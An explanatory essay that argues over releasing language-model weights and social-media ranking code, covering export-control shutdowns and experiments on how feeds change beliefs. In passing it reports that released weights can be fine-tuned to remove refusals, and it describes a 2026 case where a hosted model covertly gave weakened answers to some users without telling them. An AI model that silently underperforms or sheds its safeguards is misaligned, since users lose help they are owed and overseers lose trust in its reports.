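# Arguments for and against public release of model weights and recommender-system code

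## What becomes public when model weights or ranking code are released?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and write text. Recommender systems select and order the posts in a social media feed. A small number of companies run the most widely used systems of both kinds, and some have published parts of them for anyone to download. AI developers publish model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, while platforms publish ranking code, the program that orders the posts.

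Supporters argue that both kinds of release limit the power of a few companies and governments over what people read and say. Critics answer that nobody can take back released weights, that some people will misuse them, and that published ranking code either reveals little or helps manipulators. Both sides tend to call every release "open," although what the public gets differs greatly from one to another.

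### Model weights

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into numbers, and runs those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model weights are the multipliers in this calculation. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, defines them as numerical parameters that a model learns during training and that let it map inputs to outputs. Programmers don't set the weights by hand. A training program runs the model on huge amounts of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the predictions.

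Model weights take a great deal of computing to produce but are easy to copy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, and training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The resulting file is 60.8 GiB, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB, about what a decent laptop has. To run a model, a user also needs its architecture (the layout of its layers) and a program to carry out the calculation, both of which developers normally publish with the weights. The weights have no labels explaining what they do, and an engineer cannot read them the way one reads source code.

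Many people use a hosted model and never handle the weights themselves. They type into a web page, or their software sends text through an API (a connection between programs), and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can log it, screen it for abuse, ban the account, swap in a retrained version overnight, or switch the model off. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which a US Commerce Department order forced the developer Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline. Such an order works because only the developer and its partners have usable copies.

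The Chinese developer Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 first as a hosted service and then as downloadable weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It published the weights on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which is too large for a typical laptop, but an organisation with the hardware could now run K3 on its own machines whether or not Moonshot had capacity for new customers.

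People who have the weights can also change the model's behaviour, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training, but it needs far less computing because it starts from weights that already work well. A company might fine-tune a model on its own support tickets, or a lab might use papers from one branch of chemistry. Some developers also allow fine-tuning of hosted models, but CSET points out that the developer mediates or oversees it and can forbid it.

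The developer therefore loses most of its control over a model after releasing the weights. OpenAI says in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Refusals that a developer has trained into a model remain in the released weights unless someone trains them out. Filters, monitoring and account bans operate on the developer's servers and are not included in the release, and OpenAI warns businesses that they may have to build their own replacements. The developer can publish a better version later, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in 2025, but the old copies still work.

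Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models have "no undo button". The developer keeps mostly legal control, such as a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms restrain anyone who intends to ignore them, and they cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

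### Degrees of release

Developers can keep a model entirely private, release enough for outsiders to rebuild it, or choose something in between. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service or its partners, often for a fee. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the training data and code are public. An open-source model comes with enough code, information about its training data, and rights for others to study, change and rebuild it.

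A developer can also move along this scale in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It held back the full version for fear of misuse, such as fake news. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that the company released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, while four partner research organisations examined the unreleased full model. OpenAI released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

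The strictest widely cited standard for the open end of the scale comes from the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the established definition of open-source software. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition starts from four freedoms. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer has to supply:

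- the parameters, including the weights
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"

The wording on data is a compromise. Developers who trained on material they cannot legally share do not have to publish it, but they must describe where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it.

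Few of the best-known models qualify as open-source AI. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, lists Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among those that do not comply, and gives OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, as examples that do. Kimi K3 falls short because of its licence and its lack of published training data. The licence, which appears on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, requires a company to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it sells access to the model and its group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, so such a company needs permission. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), offers the weights, a technical report and three pieces of infrastructure software, but no training data.

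People disagree about whether this gap matters. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the institute that releasing only the weights is "open distribution", because outsiders can run the model but cannot find out what went into it or why it behaves as it does. Frank counters in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that most users can save money and customise a model without reproducing it, and that the training data is in any case roughly the whole scrapable internet plus the outputs of other models.

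They are talking about different benefits. Frank is right that weights are enough to run a model without anyone's permission. His remark about the data is weaker, because developers choose what to keep from the internet and what to throw away. An outsider who wants to know why a model slants its answers on a political question would want to see those choices.

### How a feed ranks posts

A ranking algorithm has a harder sorting problem than its users usually notice. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, explained in its own account that year that it had to cut roughly 500 million posts a day down to the handful that one person sees. It ran the whole procedure about five billion times a day, and a run took under 1.5 seconds on average. Most large feeds follow some version of these four steps:

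1. **Gather candidates.** The system pulls together posts that might interest this user. Twitter collected about 1,500 for each request, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from strangers.
2. **Predict reactions.** A trained model estimates how likely this user is to like, repost or answer each candidate. Twitter's was a neural network with about 48 million parameters and ten such predictions per post. The newer system that X (2026) documents has a list of fifteen, among them the chances that the user will block the author or report the post.
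3. **Combine the predictions into a score.** The system turns each post's predictions into one number and sorts the posts by it.
4. **Filter and mix.** It drops posts that break the rules or that the user has already seen, avoids long runs from one author, and blends in advertisements. Some filtering also happens before the scoring.

The third step is a weighted sum:

S = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ

Here k runs over the possible reactions, such as a like, a reply or a report. pₖ is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in way k, and wₖ is the score weight of that reaction, a multiplier set by people at the platform. Score weights are unrelated to model weights, and a feed has perhaps ten or twenty of them. Reactions the platform wants more of get positive score weights, while blocks, mutes and reports get negative ones, which push a post down.

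An example with invented probabilities shows how score weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose the model gives a photo of a friend's dog a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, and gives a quarrelsome political post 5%, 1% and 3%. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the score weights that Twitter published after an early revision in 2023: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. On these three reactions, the dog photo scores 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.255 and the political post scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.44. The political post ranks first, though the user is four times as likely to like the dog photo. If the reply weight were 1, with the same predictions and the same program, the dog photo would score 0.13 and rank above the political post, which would score 0.065.

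### Four things a platform could publish

When a platform announces that it has opened its algorithm, then, it could mean any of four things.

| Layer | What it contains | What outsiders still lack if they have only this |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that gathers candidates, asks the model for predictions, adds up scores and filters | The predictions, the current multipliers and the users' histories |
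| Trained ranking model | The learned numbers that produce each pₖ | The multipliers, and the live data that the model needs as input |
| Score weights and other settings | Each wₖ, plus boosts, penalties and cut-offs | The probabilities that the multipliers apply to |
| Data | Posts, follows, and the record of who reacted to what | The program and the choices that turn this record into a feed |

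Twitter's release of 31 March 2023 shows that ranking code and the weights it uses can be separate disclosures. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* and found that the code did not contain the score formula, which he considered the most important disclosure. Engineers adjust the score weights often, so Twitter stored them separately and had to publish them separately. Twitter soon revised the weights. A reply at first counted as much as 27 reposts, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, and the revision halved that ratio.

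The trained models and the data stayed private because releasing them would expose what individual users had done on the site. Narayanan accepts this reason, but the omission is serious. He argues that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. If he is right, the code is the easiest part for platforms to release but also one of the less informative.

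Released ranking code may be becoming even less informative. X released new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's documentation describes a system with no hand-engineered features and few hand-written rules, in which a large model learns what is relevant from each user's past reactions. X presents this as a simplification, but Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, concludes that any slant in the feed now lies in the trained model, where a reader of the code will not find it. X had not published that final model or its training data, and the score weights also appeared to be missing. An update in May added a miniature model that outsiders can run, which shows how the parts fit together but does not reproduce anyone's feed.

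The main difference between the two kinds of release is that model weights give outsiders a working system, while ranking code usually gives them only a description of one. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer control what that copy does. The system that ranking code describes usually still runs on the platform's servers, using data and settings that the platform controls. People can read the code, which they can't do with weights, and it can be informative. But the platform still controls the feed, and outsiders can't confirm from the code alone that the servers run the published version.

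The releases that come up most often in this debate are:

- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages.
- **March 2023:** The weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had meant for approved researchers, leak onto the open internet.
- **31 March 2023:** Twitter publishes much of its recommendation code.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases the weights of R1, a model close to the best closed ones of the time.
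- **5 August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- **20 January 2026:** X publishes the code of its rebuilt feed.
- **27 July 2026:** Moonshot AI releases the weights of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

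## Why would open release check concentrated control of communication?

Advocates of release usually state one or two steps of their argument and leave the rest to the reader. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. People get more and more of their news, answers and opinions through feeds and AI assistants.
2. A few companies run most of those feeds and assistants.
3. A company that runs one can slant what passes through it, withhold some of it, or cut people off. A government with authority over the company can make it do the same.
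4. Nobody should hold that much power over what others read and say, however good their intentions.
5. Publishing model weights or ranking code weakens that power.
6. No other remedy would weaken it as much at a lower cost.

Therefore developers and platforms should publish.

The fourth step is purely a value judgement. The others are at least partly empirical, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Concentration is fairly easy to show for the most capable models. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new one in the billions of dollars. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing, which leaves most countries little prospect of training a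 rival model.

The step about slanting and withholding contains two claims. The first, that operators can change what a feed shows or what an assistant says, is clearly true. The second, that these changes affect what people believe, is harder to establish, and researchers have tested it in separate experiments. Advocates say least about the last two steps, although the case for publishing depends on them.

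### Exit, inspection and competition

Release could weaken an operator's power in three ways. People could run their own copy instead of depending on the operator (exit). They could find out what the system does and object to it (inspection). Other companies could build rival products from what the operator published (competition). Model weights and ranking code differ considerably in how much they enable each of these.

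| | Model weights | Ranking code |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Strong for anyone with suitable hardware | Almost none, because the posts and the people stay on the platform |
| Inspection | Partial: outsiders can test a copy at will but cannot read the numbers | Partial: outsiders can read the rules but usually not the trained model |
| Competition | Strong: a rival can start from a finished model | Weak: a rival gets the design but no users |

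So the argument for weights relies mainly on exit and competition, while the argument for ranking code is almost entirely about inspection. Someone who downloads X's code because they dislike X's feed still has to go to X for their friends' posts. (Middleware, which lets a third party rank a platform's posts, would offer more of an exit.)

A researcher with a copy of a model's weights can ask the model the same ten thousand questions this month and next, knowing that nobody has altered it in between. But the developer's own chatbot may run the same weights with extra instructions or filters that outsiders never see, so testing the downloaded model doesn't establish how the chatbot responds to its users.

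Competition can help people who never download a model. If a dozen companies host versions of an open-weight model, a customer who dislikes one version can switch to another, which gives each company a reason to keep its customers happy.

### The argument about assistants

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is probably the best-known advocate of this view. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he warned, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, of a future in which a few companies control "our information diet". He expects assistants to replace search engines and to sit between people and nearly everything digital, including a menu read through smart glasses.

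LeCun argues that nobody, however well-intentioned, can build an unbiased assistant, because people disagree about what counts as bias. He also thinks that big companies slant their products mostly out of fear of offending customers, and that their engineers' politics matter little. Democracies dealt with the same problem in newspapers by having many of them. Since only a few companies can afford to train a base model, LeCun wants some of those models released so that governments, charities, firms and groups of citizens can fine-tune their own versions. One of his examples is an Indian project, funded by a founder of the software company Infosys, to make Meta's Llama 2 work in all 22 of the country's official languages.

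The newspaper comparison is a good one, but it makes the remedy look somewhat better than it is. Assistants fine-tuned from the same base model can differ in language and opinion and still share the same gaps, like newspapers that take most of their copy from one news agency. The remedy also needs somebody rich to keep publishing base models. LeCun had left Meta by the time he spoke at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, in 2026. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports his interviewer's remark that people no longer looked to Meta to lead on open models, and says the most advanced ones now come from Chinese labs. LeCun's own answer is Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared open model across many institutions.

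Alex Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI tools, and is concerned with people who have reason to fear their own government. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who needs AI to plan a protest in one night. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where staff could read them, spies could steal them and a government could demand them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, her questions stay there. Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out billions of people, though this matters less for chatbots with a free version.

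This is the clearest example of exit that any of the advocates gives, but it is partly a hope. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI agents that activists need, and he describes local AI as still in its early stages. He goes too far in writing that no one can stop a person from downloading a model from a site such as Hugging Face. Governments block websites, although people can also carry a copy across a border on a memory stick. A local model is also no help once the police have seized the laptop it runs on.

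In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic have permission to use a model for now, under rules the company can tighten. If AI becomes central to economic life, he suggests, this could be like the difference between free yeomen, who farmed their own land, and serfs. A downloaded model may be older and weaker than the hosted one, but nobody can change the owner's terms of use.

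Companies make a more commercial version of the argument. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026 and hosted by Microsoft, has more than 200 signatories. They argue that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure, weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. They say open weights let an organisation keep control of its data, adapt a model to its needs, run it where it likes and avoid being locked in to one supplier. They also expect more competition among chip makers, cloud companies and application developers. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but reply that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too, a claim that needs its own evidence.

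The letter is about customers and contains almost nothing on what citizens read or say, so it supports LeCun's conclusion, but not really for his reason. The signatories also don't ask for any openness in feeds, although they include Meta, Google and Pinterest, which run some of the largest.

### Musk's argument about feeds

Elon Musk said he wanted to publish Twitter's code mainly to earn users' trust. In March 2023, five months after he bought the company, he wrote on Twitter that its own staff did not fully understand the algorithm. He predicted that publishing it would be embarrassing at first, but that outsiders would find silly things in it, Twitter would fix them, and recommendations would improve quickly. On the day of the release, he said independent outsiders should be able to work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see.

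An owner who expects outsiders to notice manipulation of the feed has a reason to avoid it. But Twitter's 2023 release did not give outsiders enough to detect manipulation, because the company withheld the trained models and the data. Even a release that did would leave the owner in control of the feed. Inspection restrains an owner only if someone can act on the findings, such as users who are able to leave, advertisers, journalists or a regulator.

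### Access changed and cut off in 2026

Advocates' two best examples of operators using their control come from the same week of June 2026. Both involved Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released on 9 June.

Anthropic itself was responsible for the first. It had set Fable 5 to pass risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model and notify the user. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that users who made requests about developing cutting-edge AI got a deliberately weakened answer and no notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage about this limit from the model's system card, the safety document Anthropic published with it. The passage gives the design of AI chips and of systems for training large models as examples of affected work.

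Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access in an underhand way. Within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, though it did not say it would remove them. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make, whether or not it decided well.

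This is direct evidence that an operator can quietly withhold help from selected users. It is also evidence that protest can work without releasing weights. But people could protest only because Anthropic had disclosed the practice, in one paragraph of a 319-page document. A company that didn't disclose it could have continued the practice for much longer.

The US government caused the second event. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity model that Fable 5 is built on. The directive covered all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. A US official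 confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The script got a friendly reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern and an error message at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

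Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies back onto Mythos 5 in late June, and that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Bove adds that the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

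Many people outside the United States saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch". Nolan quotes Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, as saying that Europeans had always known about their dependence but never really felt it. *Dependence Day?*, a paper on the site of France's AI and digital council (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), likened the American approach to China's, in which the state asserts control.

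The order shows how quickly a government can cut off a hosted model, and how many people it can affect by writing to one company. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access. The order is weaker evidence about control of communication, because the government's stated concern was hacking, not what people were reading or writing, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout.

The French consultancy inno3 argues that open weights would have prevented the cut-off, because a model published without access controls in principle falls outside the US export rules. In practice, nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. A government could still order a developer not to publish the next model.

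### Does dispersing the power make people safer?

If the government had been right about Fable 5 and the jailbreak had made serious attacks possible, Anthropic could have withdrawn a hosted model in an evening, but nobody could have withdrawn published weights. The main objection of principle to release is that this permanence, which protects Gladstein's dissident, would have protected the attackers too. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, accepts that release removes the gatekeeper.

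Gatekeepers can also refuse governments. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. If Anthropic had published the weights, a licence would have been almost its only means of refusing. Gladstein himself writes that authoritarian states, especially China, already use AI for surveillance and censorship. These states can download open weights as easily as their opponents can.

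Advocates reply that a gatekeeper protects the public only while it has good judgement and the courage to resist pressure. LeCun considers it arrogant to think that only a few people are fit to control AI. The terms that ended the June cut-off lend the advocates' reply some support, since Anthropic worked more closely with the government after the dispute than before it.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of power as one. The power to slant what millions of people read comes mostly from having millions of users, whom a download does not provide, whereas the ability to find and exploit software flaws comes with the model itself. So publishing a model that is good at summarising the news and poor at hacking would spread control over information at little risk. Anthropic takes roughly this position, according to Alexander, who quotes it as supporting open-weight models "that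 don't have dangerous capabilities". But general-purpose models tend to become good at both, and Alexander reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year.

Another objection is that governments could check these companies without any release. A law could require a company to announce changes to its model or forbid it to discriminate among customers, and competition authorities could block mergers. Anthropic also wants a power to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It said the June directive was not such a process. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money and enough computing power to work near the frontier. European politicians called for home-grown models and data centres. The European Commission's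 plan, unveiled shortly before the cut-off, aims for about €422 billion in investment over ten years, but the Commission has not yet said exactly how it will pay for it.

Some of these remedies would do more for feeds than publishing code could. But regulation and competition law need an authority that wants to limit control instead of using it. Gladstein's dissident cannot appeal to a regulator, because she is hiding from the state. A hospital in Lyon could not expect much from American law in June, since the directive was aimed at foreigners. The case for release as a check on power is therefore strongest where people have no independent court or regulator to turn to.

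### Commercial interests on both sides

Most of the organisations in this debate stand to make or lose money from its outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Gladstein writes that it has bought Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them. Cloud companies rent out computing to run these models, and start-ups that use them save the cost of training their own. The letter's signatories also defend distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which is a cheap way to catch up with a leader. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which signed the letter.

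While he worked at Meta, LeCun explained the company's motives for giving its model away. Meta earns its money from advertising and business customers, he said, so the release costs it little. Outsiders improve the model for free, and Meta can buy any application its users like. LeCun has since started his own company, AMI Labs.

Closed developers have at least as much at stake, because they sell access. The Fable 5 system card notes that Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, so the hidden limits protected the company's business as well as any safety goal. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while holding others back. LeCun accuses companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal. Alexander, however, knew of nobody who had openly led calls for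 a ban.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, notes that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed the July letter, and says it had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June. The second claim seems overstated, because Anthropic complained about how the government had used its power but said in the same statement that the government should have such a power. OpenAI and Google did sign, a few days late, which seems inconsistent with Gladstein's claim that the top American AI companies oppose open weights. But both sell closed models, and the letter doesn't commit its signatories to releasing anything.

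## How much do feeds and chatbots change what people believe?

Researchers have tested how much control over a feed or chatbot changes people's opinions by randomly assigning people to different versions and surveying them afterwards. The results vary greatly depending on whether researchers measured what people saw, what they thought about an issue, how they felt about the other party, or which party they supported.

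Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A shift of 0.1 SD is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to ahead of about 54% of it.

### What ranking changes in the feed

The clearest effects are on what people see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred American users of X would get in 2023 in each of its two feeds, the chronological "Following" feed of posts from accounts the user follows and the "For you" feed ranked by the algorithm. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3% and the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts rose by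 one point. The algorithm therefore tilted feeds to the right, but its effect on traditional news was much larger.

In January 2018, Facebook gave less prominence to posts from public pages. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that the share of political posts in users' feeds changed immediately and sharply, and that the change lasted.

A political tilt in a feed doesn't prove that the owner ordered it. Gauthier and colleagues point out that Huszár and colleagues (2022) found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, favoured right-wing content long before Musk bought the company. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest a cause that requires no such order. They compared the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 with the values those users said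 they held. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict slightly with those values, with an average correlation of −0.15, and more so for Democrats than for Republicans.

The researchers' explanation is that people reply to posts they object to, and X then shows them more posts of the same kind because it weights predicted replies heavily when it scores posts. This is plausible, but the researchers have not tested this feedback loop directly, and their data on individual users' reactions came from only 149 people.

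In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023, asking each about ten tweets from their ranked feed and ten from a chronological feed, mixed together. The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile to the other political side, and readers said the political ones made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, though the new selection may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader. The study measured reactions to single tweets straight after reading, so it can't establish whether anyone's attitudes changed for longer.

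A table in the 2023 preprint of the same title lists the accounts that gained and lost most from ranking. Musk's account gained the most, with a difference of 1,236 between the ranked and chronological timelines, compared with 144 for the runner-up. Reuters lost the most, at −518. Musk's tweets drew many reactions, so a system built on engagement might have favoured them anyway.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

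Gauthier and colleagues also tested whether the feed changed opinions, without X's cooperation. Between July and September 2023, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

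Turning on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation and immigration. An index of all these attitudes rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

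Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index moved by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, and it did not move to the left. This was the larger group, with 3,759 people, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the missing effect.

The researchers think the difference comes from whom people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists, and those accounts stay in a user's feed after the algorithm is turned off. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. If this is right, an operator can have a lasting influence on a user through a fairly short period of recommendations, and the user can't undo it by changing a setting.

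The evidence for an effect on opinion comes from 1,206 people who had opted out of X's default feed, and they may be unusual. They were older and better educated than the other users and visited X more often. Adjusting for these traits didn't change the result, but the researchers could not rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, and Democrats' views hardly changed. About 85% of participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed.

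### Why Meta's experiment found nothing

The best-known earlier result comes from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023). During the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. The political content in their feeds changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments with Meta limited reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements, and found no effect on polarisation either.

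These results conflict less with Gauthier and colleagues' than they appear to. Guess and colleagues only turned the algorithm off, which had no effect in the X experiment either. By 2020 most Facebook users had spent years following and befriending people the platform had suggested, and a chronological feed would still have shown those people's posts. This account fits experiments in which people left Facebook altogether and so lost those posts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation and one from 2020 that reduced reported support for Trump, though the second effect missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

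Platform and timing probably also matter. People turn to X for politics more than to other large platforms, and X's algorithm favoured one side. The Meta experiment ran during a presidential campaign, when many voters had presumably made up their minds, whereas Gauthier and colleagues asked about fairly new events in a summer with no national election. The length of the experiments doesn't explain the difference, since the Meta experiment, which found no effect, ran longer. To settle the question for Facebook, researchers would need to turn the algorithm on for people who had never used it, and such people are now hard to find.

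### Feelings about the other party

Neither of these experiments changed affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers who targeted particular kinds of post did change it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, wrote a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed before it appears on the screen, without the platform's help. (*Science* published a later version in 2025.) In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users ran it for ten days, with their feeds unchanged for the first three. A language model picked out political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension pushed them down for some users and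 added more for others.

The effects were small. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and users who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that come close to zero. The researchers equate the changes with about three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation, a comparison that makes them seem large. The final survey ran the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which suggests that an operator could adjust feeds in the same way without most users noticing.

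*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as promoting posts that both Democrats and Republicans would value, or adding news from a range of reliable outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

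Six months of changed ranking therefore moved people about as far as one week had in the earlier experiment. The two teams changed different posts and measured slightly different things, but the comparison gives no sign that such effects keep growing. Stray and colleagues argue that their figure is too low, because they couldn't alter feeds on phones and a platform that changed its ranking for everyone would also change what people choose to post.

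These experiments all measured the effect of ranking itself, and none tested what happens when a platform tells users how it ranks posts. Simulations of X's published scoring rule, such as the one in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), model which posts spread but not what readers come to believe.

### A chatbot with a political message

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company then began publishing its prompts. This lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, but it has the same gaps as publishing ranking code. The servers may use a different text, and a slant may come from training instead.

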